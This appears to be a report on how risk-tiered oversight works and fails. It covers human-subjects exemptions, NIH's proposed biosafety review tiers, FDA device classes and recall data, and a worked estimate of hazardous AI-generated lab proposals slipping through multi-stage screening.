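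Such policies help explain why track sizes vary so much. Of roughly 105,000 initial reviews in a year around 1995, 58% went to a full board, 25% were expedited and 17% were exempt. At the Colorado campus described earlier, the full-board share was only 2% in fiscal 2025. These figures do not show a trend, because the institutions differ and clinical trials made up much of the 1990s workload. But they do mean that one can't judge how dangerous an institution's research is from the size of its tracks.

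Bell and colleagues also asked administrators how often their board overruled a claim of exemption. Forty-five per cent said never, and another 41% said in fewer than one case in 20. Either most claims were sound or boards seldom looked closely. Hall and colleagues later found an error rate that makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

### What happened when the exempt track grew

The revised Common Rule raised the number of exempt categories from six to eight, so it offers a partial test of whether exempting more studies does harm. In *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections* (2025), Tsan, who also worked on the 2020 study of VA boards, followed more than 100 VA research facilities through the change. Exempt studies rose from 960 (6.1% of active protocols) in 2016 to 3,170 (21.9%) in 2024.

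If one exempt study in six still needed review, the number that wrongly skipped it would have risen from about 160 to about 530. But the VA's auditors, who examined between 3,200 and 3,800 protocols a year, found only one study over nine years that had gone ahead without the IRB approval it needed.

These results are hard to reconcile. If the 2024 audits had covered exempt studies in proportion to their numbers, they would have included about 700, and an error rate of one in six would have produced more than 100 violations. The auditors found none that year. It seems most likely that they accepted exemptions on file as valid, without working through the decision charts again as Hall and colleagues had done. Such audits would catch researchers who never asked for a decision but miss boards' wrong decisions. VA boards may also have become far more accurate, or the broader categories may now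 allow many of the exemptions that were once errors.

Serious, unexpected adverse events related to research numbered 0.39 per 100 audited protocols in 2016 and 0.78 in 2024, with fluctuations in between and no statistically significant trend. These figures are mildly reassuring, but exempt studies are mostly surveys and work with existing records, which rarely injure anyone physically. If a nurse lost a job because survey answers leaked, that harm might never appear in the figures.

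Tsan nevertheless concludes that the revision appears to have weakened protection, because some failures became more common. Missing or unsigned consent documents rose from 0.03% of those audited in 2016 to 0.12% in 2024, and missing privacy authorisations from 0.56% to 0.85%. The evidence that the revision caused these increases is weak. The consent figure had already reached 0.11% in 2018, before the revision took effect, and the study had no comparison group. The pandemic may also have distorted the later figures, since both peaked in 2021.

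Better evidence would have to come from outside the boards, and federal regulators collect little of it. GAO found about 2,300 US boards in operation. OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the Food and Drug Administration averaged 133. Those inspections check compliance with the regulations, and neither agency had assessed how well IRB review protects people. Rosenfeld points out that a direct test would be difficult because it would need a comparison group of people who took part in research that no board had reviewed.

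## How do biosafety committees sort laboratory experiments by risk?

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) oversee laboratory work that could infect or poison someone, or do damage if something escaped. They sort this work mainly by the organism involved and what the laboratory plans to do with it, whereas human-subjects boards sort studies mainly by what researchers will do to people. The IBCs' rules may soon change, because NIH proposed a policy with three tiers of review on August 19, 2026. The current rules do not allow the lightest tier, delegated review.

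NIH's draft keeps the current requirement that a committee have at least five members, including two who have no other tie to the institution and represent the surrounding community. The committee independently assesses how securely the laboratory must contain the work, and considers the facilities, procedures and staff training. Its approval specifies a containment level and any other conditions. A false clearance can therefore mean that a worthwhile experiment runs in a laboratory with too little containment.

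### Risk groups and biosafety levels

A risk group describes a microbe, while a biosafety level describes the laboratory that handles it. Both run from 1 to 4.

| | Risk group (RG) | Biosafety level (BSL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to cause disease in healthy adults | Open benches and basic precautions |
| 2 | Causes disease that is rarely serious and often treatable | Restricted access, with safety cabinets for work that creates splashes or aerosols |
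| 3 | Causes serious or fatal disease, though treatment may exist | Controlled airflow, with cabinets for all work with the agent |
| 4 | Causes serious or fatal disease, usually with no treatment | Full-body suits or sealed cabinets in an isolated area |

The standard US reference on biosafety levels is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a handbook from NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

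The two numbers often match, but not always. A weakened strain of an RG3 microbe may be safe at BSL-2, and a procedure that sprays droplets into the air may call for more protection than the microbe's risk group suggests. People may often confuse the two scales. In a survey of people in the field by ABSA International (2026), the association of biosafety professionals, one respondent complained that the two are "now interchangeable".

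NIH's draft requires reviewers to consider the microbe, any genetic changes to it, and how staff will handle it, including any use of needles, animals or large cultures. A screener that only looked up the organism would therefore make mistakes.

### The current tiers

The rules now in force are the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, they cover all such research at any organisation that receives NIH support for it, regardless of who funds the particular project. The Guidelines apply based on the technique used, so growing an unmodified pathogen is not covered, however dangerous it is, though other rules may apply.

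Section III of the Guidelines grades experiments as follows:

| Section | Typical work | What the laboratory needs |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe drug resistance that could make a disease harder to treat | Approval from NIH and the IBC |
| III-B | Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins | Approval from NIH and the IBC |
| III-C | Transferring genes into human participants | Approval from the IBC |
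| III-D | Modifying RG2, RG3 or RG4 microbes; many animal experiments; large cultures | Approval from the IBC |
| III-E | Many modifications of harmless microbes | Notice to the IBC when work starts |
| III-F | Most cloning in *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain | Nothing |

Sources disagree even on this short list. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) and UC San Diego's *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* both group III-C with the work that needs NIH's approval, probably because NIH used to review gene-transfer trials too. In its August table comparing the current and proposed rules, NIH (2026) mentions only the committee for III-C. A screener that relied on either university's outline would refer III-C experiments to NIH unnecessarily.

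The same table confirms that the Guidelines do not permit delegated review. The full committee must review every experiment that needs approval, so a request to add a fluorescent marker to *Salmonella* goes into the same queue as a request to modify an RG4 virus.

### The tiers NIH has proposed

The draft would replace the Guidelines and cover unmodified pathogens and toxins as well as genetic modification. In slides presented beforehand, NIH (2026) said it aimed for oversight resources "calibrated to risk". Comments closed on October 19, and NIH does not appear to have issued a final policy as of early December 2026. The policy would take effect six months after final publication, so the current Guidelines should apply until at least June 2027.

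| Who must approve | What the tier covers |
|---|---|
| NIH and the IBC | Emerging, novel or animal-borne agents for which the handbook gives no risk group or minimum containment; first requests to lower containment for RG3 or RG4 agents, or to go below BSL-2 for organisms with gene drives |
| The IBC | Unmodified RG3 and RG4 agents; genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms not listed in another tier; toxins on the federal select-agent list; prions; primary cells that may carry an infection; requests to lower containment for RG2 agents, or for RG3 and RG4 agents where NIH has already agreed to it; clinical research with higher-risk biological products |
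| One IBC member or a subgroup | Unmodified RG2 agents; genetically modified RG1 agents; transgenic organisms at BSL-1; plasmids and some disabled viral vectors that carry reporter genes or other low-risk genes; well-characterised cell lines; other protein toxins; minor amendments |

A gene drive is a genetic element that spreads through a population faster than normal inheritance allows, and prions are misfolded proteins that cause brain disease. The draft does not cover unmodified RG1 microbes or genetically modified plants.

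NIH's draft policy requires approval before work starts for everything within its scope, so it has no exempt track in the sense used for human-subjects research. It would save time for laboratories that now have to wait for a committee meeting. But for cloning in *E. coli* K-12, which usually needs no approval today, the draft seems to add a reviewer. An institution might argue that such work is out of scope, because the policy covers only research with a "known or potential risk to human health". However, NIH lists reporter plasmids in the delegated tier, which suggests that it expects someone to review them.

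The draft also defines genetic modification broadly, including stable changes that a laboratory produces by passaging (repeatedly transferring a microbe from one culture or animal to the next). A long series of transfers meant to select new variants of an RG2 virus would therefore go to the full committee, while a single transfer of the unmodified virus could go to one reviewer. This partly prevents proposers from getting lighter review by splitting a project into small steps, but only if reviewers can tell from the proposal that a series is planned.

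The federal government has also created a prohibited tier above these three. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the White House released a policy on July 28 restricting some international research and "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is broadly work that could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. The policy replaces frameworks built around a list of pathogens with one based on the possible consequences of the work. Infection Control Today (2026) reported that the policy would end federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research and was due to take effect in mid-November. An IBC's approval would not make such an experiment eligible for federal money.

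### Safeguards on delegated review

A delegate can refer any case to the full committee. The draft lists no warning signs that would make referral compulsory, so the safeguard depends on the delegate's ability to recognise an unusual case. Nobody may review a project in which they take part or have a financial interest.

The committee must also be told of each delegated approval when the delegate grants it, and receive a full report at its next meeting for the minutes, which the institution has to publish. The experiment may have started by that meeting, whereas William & Mary's two-week comment period for animal research comes before a significant change goes ahead. A committee that received 1,000 of these reports a month could do little more than file them, so reporting after the fact would also lose much of its value at high volume.

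The strongest safeguard, which applies before anyone chooses a reviewer, is that a microbe's absence from NIH's lists of RG2, RG3 and RG4 agents does not put it in RG1. The lists give only representative examples, so the laboratory and the committee have to assess an unlisted microbe from its known and potential properties and its relationship to listed agents. This is roughly the reverse of the presumption of minimal risk in human-subjects review. It takes extra time when an unlisted microbe turns out to be harmless, but it prevents a screener from treating missing information as evidence of safety.

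For some unknowns, the draft goes further and uses an **escalation rule**, a fixed condition that sends a proposal to stricter review whatever its risk score. If the handbook gives no risk group or minimum containment level for an emerging, novel or animal-borne agent, the committee cannot approve the work until NIH has authorised it, and a delegate cannot waive this requirement, however confident they are.

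No one yet knows how often delegated review would miss a hazard. The Guidelines forbid delegated review, so committees have no record of delegated decisions under them that researchers could check the way Hall and colleagues checked exemptions.

### Where AI enters the draft

In the NIH scheme, AI appears only in the definition of a novel agent or organism, meaning one that is deliberately designed and does not exist in nature. NIH's examples include "organisms generated by synthetic biology in conjunction with artificial intelligence". The tiers depend on what the laboratory will handle, so an ordinary experiment with an ordinary microbe stays on the same track if an AI system proposes it.

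Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 reporter plasmids, each with the gene for a fluorescent protein behind a different promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches a gene on. The laboratory will put them into *E. coli* K-12 and see which bacteria glow most brightly. Today this work would normally be exempt. If the laboratory used BL21, another harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, it would normally only have to notify the committee.

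Under the draft, both versions would go to a delegate, who would check the host, the inserted genes and the laboratory's procedures, and would probably approve the work at BSL-1. If one registration covered the whole set, the delegate would do one review instead of 1,000.

If the system suggests *Salmonella* as the host because the promoters came from it, the laboratory would be modifying an RG2 microbe, and the full committee normally reviews such work. But the delegated list also includes plasmids that express reporter genes, without naming a host, so a lenient screener could keep the project under the lighter delegated review. NIH could remove the ambiguity by limiting that entry to RG1 hosts.

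**A designed virus.** Suppose instead that an AI system designs a virus to carry genes into human cells. It combines parts of two known viruses with stretches of sequence that the model wrote itself. The project would go through these steps:

1. The investigator identifies the risk groups of the two source viruses, works out what each part does, and considers whether the combination could be more dangerous than either source.
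2. The committee makes its own assessment. It finds no risk group or minimum containment for the new virus, and it may not assume RG1.
3. The committee's chair or the biosafety officer petitions NIH, with a full description of the virus, the materials and the planned experiments, along with the committee's assessment and any supporting data.
4. NIH decides on a containment level.
5. The committee can then approve the work, and may demand stricter precautions than NIH did.

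The weak step is the first, in which reviewers are supposed to consider how much of the genome came from each parent and initially assume that every sequence works as it did in its original host. This is a sensible, cautious method for a virus assembled from natural parts. But a sequence that a model wrote from scratch may have no parent or original host, which leaves reviewers without a starting point. The escalation rule sends the case to NIH, but the draft includes no special method for NIH to judge it either.

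The number of petitions could be a problem here too. NIH promises timely review of requests to lower containment but sets no deadline, and the draft does not specify whether one petition can cover a family of related designs. If it cannot, 100 variants would require 100 petitions. NIH plans to publish its decisions to allow lower containment for RG3 and RG4 agents, and a committee could then approve the same arrangement itself. If NIH also published its decisions on novel agents, it would avoid some repeat reviews, at least for designs that closely resembled earlier ones.

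Read literally, the definition of "novel" also includes a glowing *E. coli*, since it is a deliberately designed organism that does not exist in nature. It stays out of the top tier only because that tier covers "agents", and NIH defines a biological agent as one that causes human disease. The same distinction could keep a riskier design out of the top tier. A developer who sincerely believed that a new virus could infect only bacteria might argue that it was not an agent and send it to the IBC as an ordinary genetic modification. The committee would then have to notice that nobody had tested the belief.

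### Arguments over the proposal

Most of the published reaction predates the draft. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the agency considered more than 200 comments while writing it. ABSA's response, from March 2026, supported much of what NIH went on to propose, including risk-based tiers, delegated review and coverage of unmodified pathogens. But ABSA wanted a lower bottom tier, in which some work would need only registration, and it wanted each institution to set its own criteria for delegation. NIH wrote a single national list. The two schemes would treat several kinds of work differently:

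| Work | ABSA's proposal | NIH's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter gene in a harmless bacterium | Registration only, or a designated reviewer | Delegated review |
| Well-understood genetic change to an RG2 microbe | Delegated review | Full committee |
| Small, legally exempt quantity of a select-agent toxin | Delegated review | Full committee |
| Unmodified RG2 microbe that the institution seldom handles | Full committee | Delegated review |

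The last row reflects a disagreement about what makes work risky. ABSA counts unfamiliarity as a reason for full review, which makes sense because a lone delegate is most likely to miss a hazard in work they have not seen before. But under local criteria, the same machine-generated proposal could take different tracks at different institutions, and a proposer with access to several laboratories could choose the most lenient.

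Critics disagreed about NIH's role. NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), on a discussion with the American Society for Microbiology, records a suggestion to give biosafety officers more power and exempt certain experiments from federal approval. Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stronger oversight of pathogen research, asked for universal rules written into law, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026). The draft still requires NIH approval for the top tier, but it applies only to institutions that receive NIH money. A private cloud laboratory without NIH funding could make the designed virus without review under any of these tiers, unless a customer's institution or another regulator required it.

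After the draft came out, Lingenfelter (2026) addressed that gap in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*. He asks whether comparable risks receive comparable oversight wherever the work happens, and argues that biology changes faster than regulatory categories do. The second point applies with some force to a policy that assigns tracks by risk group, because some organisms have no risk group. Still, a category for unclassified organisms is a reasonable response, provided that NIH can keep up with the cases it receives.

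The quality of delegated review also depends on who does it. One respondent to ABSA's survey feared that administrators with no laboratory experience would end up "rubber stamping" approvals. The draft reduces that risk by allowing only committee members to serve as delegates, although it does not require them to know the particular field. Another respondent wanted to remove some of the discretion by having researchers enter an agent's properties into a national online tool. The tool would return a mandatory minimum biosafety level that managers could not lower to save money. Like the web tool for human-subjects exemptions, it would depend on researchers entering the right answers.

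## What do the FDA's device classes show about harm in low-risk tiers?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and reviews the riskiest most closely. It also keeps a public record of serious failures, which researchers can match to the review each device received. Human-subjects and biosafety committees have no comparable record. Devices in the highest-risk class fail seriously at a much higher rate, but the class below contains so many more devices that it accounts for most serious failures.

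### Device classes and recall classes

Tongue depressors are in class I, powered wheelchairs in class II and implantable pacemakers in class III. A device's class largely determines what the manufacturer must do before selling it:

| Route to market | Devices that usually take it | What the manufacturer must show first |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Most class I types and some class II types | Nothing |
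| 510(k) clearance | Most other class I and class II devices | That the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate |
| De Novo classification | New low-risk or moderate-risk devices with no predicate | That the controls for class I or II are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III devices | That the device is reasonably safe and effective, normally with a clinical trial |

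The 510(k) route is named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Applicants often submit laboratory tests and a description of the device as evidence. FDA staff still examine each application, so the route resembles expedited review more than exemption. Exempt devices must still follow other rules, such as those on labelling and manufacturing quality, unless the FDA has excused them.

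Recalls have their own three classes, and the numbers run in the opposite direction, as GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) warns:

| Class | Applied to a device | Applied to a recall |
|---|---|---|
| I | Lowest risk | Serious harm or death is reasonably probable |
| II | Moderate risk | Harm is temporary or reversible, or serious harm is unlikely |
| III | Highest risk | Harm is unlikely |

A pacemaker with a deadly fault is therefore a class III device with a class I recall.

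### Sorting by type

According to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, the agency has defined about 1,700 generic types of device and given each one a class, so it does not assess the class of every product from scratch. A company with a new thermometer looks up the entry for thermometers and follows the rules there. If the right entry is unclear, the company can pay for a formal ruling. Classification also depends on the intended use, so a scalpel for cutting tissue in general and one labelled for cutting the cornea may fall under different rules.

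A committee could classify types of experiment in the same way. It might assess "reporter plasmids in harmless strains of *E. coli*" once, write down the limits, and let a screener check whether each new proposal fits. Experts with time to think would then make the difficult judgement about risk, and proposals of the same type would get the same treatment.

Any device new since 1976 automatically goes into class III, the FDA's top tier, whatever its risk, unless the agency finds it equivalent to a device that does not need premarket approval. A De Novo request can move it to a lower class. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type in class I or II, and later products can use the first one as a predicate, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*. The agency aims to decide within 150 review days. Applied to experiments, this approach would give the first proposal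 of a new kind a full committee review, after which the committee could open a lighter track for similar ones.

Under the rule for ear, nose and throat devices, set out in eCFR's *Limitations of exemptions from section 510(k)*, a device can also lose its exemption, and the manufacturer must notify the FDA, if it gets a new intended use or works by a fundamentally different technology, such as a laser in place of a blade. Moving a device from health professionals to lay users counts as a new use. By analogy, an experiment could lose its exemption if its purpose or technique changed, and perhaps if an automated laboratory replaced trained staff. A weakness of the rule is that it relies on manufacturers to recognise when their own products no longer qualify.

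### When a whole type is in the wrong class

A mistake in classifying a device type affects every product of that type. In 1988, the FDA put surgical staplers in class I, along with other manual surgical instruments. In 1994, it exempted them from 510(k) review because it had decided that reviewing them did not advance public health. In 2019, the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* listed bleeding, sepsis and death among the risks of staplers used inside the body, and proposed moving those staplers to class II.

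By then the FDA had received nearly 110,000 reports of stapler malfunctions or injuries from 2011 to 2018, about 56,000 of them in a database the public could not see, according to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*. The total includes reports about the staples themselves, which were already in class II, and there is no matching count of operations that went well. An expert panel still unanimously supported the change, which the FDA made in *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021). The order also separated internal staplers from those used on skin because the original device type was too broad.

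From 2013 to 2025, the FDA moved 33 kinds of device to a lower class and ten to a higher one, according to its *Reclassification*. New devices start in the highest class, so more moves down than up are to be expected and do not show that the FDA is lax. Exemptions can come in much larger batches. The FDA's *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions* records a single notice in July 2017 that covered 336 class II product codes.

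To change the class of an existing device type, the FDA needs new evidence, a published proposal, a panel meeting and public comment. For surgical staplers, this took about two and a half years. An automated laboratory could run a great many experiments in that time, so a committee that found problems in an audit would need the power to suspend an exemption immediately and decide on the new class later.

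### Two counts of serious recalls

*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could lead to serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had gone through the lighter 510(k) review, 21 (19%) had premarket approval and eight (7%) were exempt. The other four fell outside these groups. Zuckerman and colleagues called for reform because 78% had received the lighter review or none.

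Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, began with every device that came to market through 510(k) or PMA from 2008 to 2017. They then looked for recalls up to the end of 2019:

| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with a class I recall | 216 | 16 |
| Share of that route's devices | 0.8% | 5.2% |
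| Share of all devices with a class I recall | 93% | 7% |

The hazard ratio, which accounts for how long each device had been on the market, was 7.3 (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), so at any given age a PMA device was about seven times as likely as a 510(k) device to have its first class I recall. Yet 216 of the 232 devices with such a recall were 510(k) devices.

Both facts follow from the sizes of the tiers. If the top tier's failure rate is N times a lower tier's, the lower tier produces most of the failures whenever it is more than N times as large. There were 91 times as many 510(k) devices as PMA devices, and the PMA failure rate was about 6.7 times the 510(k) rate. The 510(k) route therefore had between 13 and 14 times as many failures (91 ÷ 6.7).

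The same arithmetic would apply to experiments. At the Colorado campus described earlier, 880 of every 1,000 submissions took one of the two lighter tracks and 20 went to the full board. If each of the 20 were ten times as likely as a lighter-track submission to cause serious harm, the lighter tracks would still account for about 80% of the harmful cases. The tenfold figure is an illustration, as nobody has measured the relative risks.

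Someone who wants to reduce total harm can't ignore the 510(k) route, but if they have time to re-examine only a few devices, they would do better to start with PMA devices. About one in 19 PMA devices had a class I recall, compared with one in 131 for 510(k).

### Why counting only recalled devices misleads

Zuckerman and colleagues started from recalls, so their percentages don't show how likely a device is to be recalled. The 510(k) route accounted for 99% of the devices in the later study, so if 510(k) and PMA devices were equally risky, it should also account for about 99% of their recalls. In the 2011 study, it accounted for 79% of the recalls from those two routes. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the recalled devices could be of any age, but it suggests that PMA devices carried the higher risk, although the 71% figure might suggest the opposite.

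Dubin and colleagues point out two further problems with such counts. Devices that have been on sale longer have had more time to fail, and a single bad device can have several recalls. Nearly a third of the recalled devices in their study had more than one.

A study that reports a recall rate can still use the wrong denominator. Manufacturers can change a PMA device by filing a supplement to the original approval. One earlier study counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices over nine years and found that 0.45% had a class I recall. Dubin and colleagues counted only the 310 original approvals and found a rate more than ten times as high. They suspect that the earlier study counted supplements as separate devices. A committee could make its full-review track look safer in the same way by counting every amendment as a new proposal.

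Neither count gives a failure rate for exempt devices, which are the nearest equivalent to experiments on the exempt track. The 2021 study left them out, and the 2011 study found eight recalls but gave no total number of exempt devices to compare them with. Eight is few for such a large group of products, but faults in exempt devices are also the least likely to kill anyone.

### What a recall does not prove

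A recall means that a manufacturer has removed or corrected a product that the FDA considers in violation of the law. It does not show that the product was in the wrong class. GAO gives the example of knee, ankle and hip implants packed in defective bags that exposed the parts to oxidation. A closer review of the implants' design would probably not have prevented this. Showing misclassification would require evidence that the controls for that class were too weak for that type of device, as the FDA eventually had for staplers.

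The high recall rate among PMA devices does not show that premarket approval fails. These devices are in the top tier because their faults can be deadly, and they might do worse with a lighter review. They are also more likely to undergo follow-up studies, which find faults that might otherwise go unnoticed, so some of the sevenfold difference may reflect better detection.

Some dangerous devices are never recalled. The manufacturer of Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, withdrew it from the market without a recall. Laparoscopic morcellators were never formally recalled either, although these surgical tools have been linked to the spread of potentially cancerous cells inside patients. The severity of a recall can also be a poor guide to the harm a device caused. Dubin and colleagues judge that a metal hip implant with a class II recall did far more harm to public health than a stapler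 with a more serious class I recall.

The record also depends heavily on manufacturers, who identified the problem themselves in 96% of the 3,934 recalls that GAO examined from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. An FDA inspector found that one company had not reported burns that its warming blanket caused to patients. GAO describes the surveillance as passive, and the FDA has acknowledged that reports are often late, incomplete or missing. A laboratory that relied on proposers to report their own accidents would have the same gaps, and a track with little monitoring could look safer than it was.

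### Could reviewers have seen the failures coming?

The FDA's broad classes seem to reflect risk, given the gap between the 510(k) and PMA rates, but finer predictions are harder. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) studied 193 devices that received premarket approval from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 68 (35.2%) had had a serious recall, defined more broadly than class I, and 20 (10.4%) had had a class I recall.

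Most features of the devices, their main trials and their regulatory history had no significant association with serious recalls. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports some exceptions:

| Feature | Outcome | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports or sustains life | Class I recall | 23.3% | 4.5% |
| Cardiovascular device | Class I recall | 16.2% | 4.3% |
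| FDA required a study after approval | Serious recall | 40.0% | 22.6% |

Class I recalls were also more common among devices whose main trial had a single group and no controls (a third) than among those whose trial had a concurrent control group (6.3%). The result for required studies could mean that FDA reviewers had recognised which devices were doubtful, or that the extra studies found more faults.

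With only 20 class I recalls, the study could easily have missed real associations. All 193 devices were also high-risk, and differences in risk among them are harder to detect than differences between high-risk and low-risk devices. The timing of the recalls is more worrying for anyone who relies on review before use. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, while the main trials had typically followed patients for six to nine months. Yet about 72% of the recalls had causes that predated marketing. Reviewers missed these faults even with clinical data, and a committee that reads a written proposal has much less evidence.

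More evidence before approval might reduce harm. Healio's *Premarket research not conducted for many CV devices* (2024) covers a study of 157 cardiovascular devices with class I recalls, in which only 6.2% of the 510(k) devices had undergone clinical testing before sale. But this study also included only recalled devices, so it cannot show whether untested devices fail more often.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares devices with and without a clinical performance study. Among 903 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology, 7.8% of those without a study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The gap narrowed after the researchers adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7%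 with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.

### Approval by similarity

Through the 510(k) route, the FDA clears a new device if it is similar enough to an older one, which may itself have reached the market the same way. Small differences can accumulate along such a chain. Suppose a committee has approved a reaction at 60°C and expedites any proposal whose temperature is within 5 degrees of any approved experiment. After ten more approvals, a laboratory could be running the reaction at 110°C, though no reviewer had considered a change of more than 5 degrees.

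This can happen without anyone trying to evade review. An AI system that optimises an experiment often starts each round from the best result of the previous one, so its proposals would form a chain.

Chains of predicates can also pass on faults. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 510(k) devices with class I recalls from 2017 to 2021 and identified the predicates of 127 of them. Of these 127 devices, 56 (44.1%) had a predicate with a class I recall, and FDA rules allow the use of such predicates. Devices whose predicates had a class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one later as devices with matched predicates that had none (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

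A new device may copy the flaw in its predicate. Or some kinds of device may be more dangerous than others, and a ventilator's predicate will usually be another ventilator. The matching may not have removed that effect entirely. Either explanation would justify closer review of any proposal based on an experiment that went wrong. But the other 71 recalled devices had no identified predicate with a class I recall, so checking predicates alone would have missed more than half of the recalled devices.

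In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, went further and recommended phasing out the 510(k) route. In an editorial that Healio quotes, Ezekiel Emanuel points out that a new statin cannot skip clinical trials just because it resembles an old one, and argues that devices need similar treatment. The main difficulty is the number of devices. In the period that Dubin and colleagues studied, the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year through 510(k) and approved 31 through PMA. Without 510(k), the number of PMA applications could have risen about ninetyfold, unless manufacturers had given up on most of their products.

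**A fixed reference point** would limit drift with less burden. If the committee compared every proposal with the original 60°C experiment, the expedited track would stop at 65°C. A laboratory that wanted to go higher would need a full review to set a new reference point, which would interrupt some harmless work. The committee would also have to decide in advance which differences matter, because a proposal could keep the same temperature but change the solvent.

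Drift affects the top tier as well. Studies that Dubin and colleagues cite found medians of 6.5 to 50 supplements per PMA device, often with little or no clinical evidence behind them. Schmitt (2023), in *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements, study suggests*, reports that supplements were associated with a roughly 30% higher risk of recall, including class I recalls. The FDA's database lists a recall under the original approval even when a later supplement introduced the fault, as happened with Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis heart lead. A committee that kept its records this way could blame the first review for a mistake made in an amendment.

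## How many hazardous proposals would a tiered system miss?

Nobody has measured how often a tiered system would clear dangerous machine-generated experiments, but we can calculate how errors at successive stages combine. In the example below, each stage catches at least 90% of the hazardous proposals that reach it, yet about 19 out of every 100 hazardous proposals still run. The accuracies and the base rate are assumptions, and plausible changes to them can roughly double or halve the number of misses.

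### A worked example

Suppose AI systems submit 100,000 proposals in a year and 100 of them are hazardous, a base rate of 0.1%. The proposals go through three stages:

1. A software screener catches 95% of the hazardous proposals and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It refers 5,090 proposals, and the other 94,910 take the exempt track.
2. An expedited reviewer reads the 5,090, sends 90% of the hazardous ones and 10% of the harmless ones to the committee, and approves the rest.
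3. The committee stops or changes 95% of the hazardous proposals it receives.

| Stage | Hazardous proposals received | Harmless proposals received | Hazardous proposals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener | 100 | 99,900 | 5 |
| Expedited reviewer | 95 | 4,995 | 9.5 |
| Committee | 85.5 | 499.5 | 4.3 |

About 585 proposals reach the committee, and about 19 hazardous ones run unchanged. Half of those get past the expedited reviewer.

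The screener correctly classifies 95% of hazardous proposals and 95% of harmless ones, but only 1.9% of its referrals are hazardous, because harmless proposals outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1. The expedited reviewer raises that share to about 15%. *One or two serological assay testing strategy for diagnosis* reports the same effect in modelled tests for hepatitis B and C. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a second test raised the share of positive results that were correct from about 10% to about 50%.

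A tiered system is less sensitive than any of its stages alone. If only the cases that test positive get a second test, the sensitivities of the two tests multiply, according to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*. Here the three stages together catch 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 81%, of hazardous proposals. Health programmes accept lower sensitivity because they can use a slow or expensive second test if few people need it, as *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains. Here the expensive test is a committee meeting. At 20 proposals per meeting, the committee needs 29 meetings a year to review 585 proposals, but would need 5,000 to review 100,000.

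The number of misses is proportional to the base rate of hazardous proposals. If ten of the 100,000 proposals were hazardous, about two would run, and if 1,000 were, about 188 would. Nobody knows the base rate for machine-generated work, and committees' rejection rates are a poor guide to it. *Health Research Ethics Committees in South Africa 12 years into democracy* reports that six committees rejected an average of 4.5% of protocols in 2002, but a committee can reject a study for reasons other than danger, and an AI system may submit thousands of harmless variations on one idea.

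### Two ways to fit the committee's capacity

Without the expedited reviewer, all 5,090 referrals would go to the committee. Only about ten hazardous proposals would run if it still caught 95%, but the committee would need to meet 255 times a year.

Alternatively, the institution could drop the expedited reviewer and set the screener to refer fewer proposals. Suppose the screener catches 80% of hazardous proposals and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The same software could plausibly produce these rates and the earlier ones at different settings. It would refer about 580 proposals, almost exactly as many as the committee reviews in the three-stage system. But the screener would miss 20 hazardous proposals, and the committee would miss another four.

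The expedited reviewer therefore prevents about five false clearances a year. At half an hour per proposal, the reviewer reads for about 2,500 hours a year, or about 490 hours for each false clearance prevented. If the reviewer's sensitivity were below about 84%, the three-stage system would miss more hazardous proposals than the strict screener and committee do on their own.

### Where the misses fall

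The table below changes one sensitivity at a time:

| Sensitivity of screener, reviewer, committee | Missed by screener | Missed by reviewer | Missed by committee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90%, 95% | 5 | 9.5 | 4.3 | 18.8 |
| **80%**, 90%, 95% | 20 | 8 | 3.6 | 31.6 |
| 95%, **70%**, 95% | 5 | 28.5 | 3.3 | 36.8 |
| 95%, **98%**, 95% | 5 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 11.6 |
| 95%, 90%, **80%** | 5 | 9.5 | 17.1 | 31.6 |

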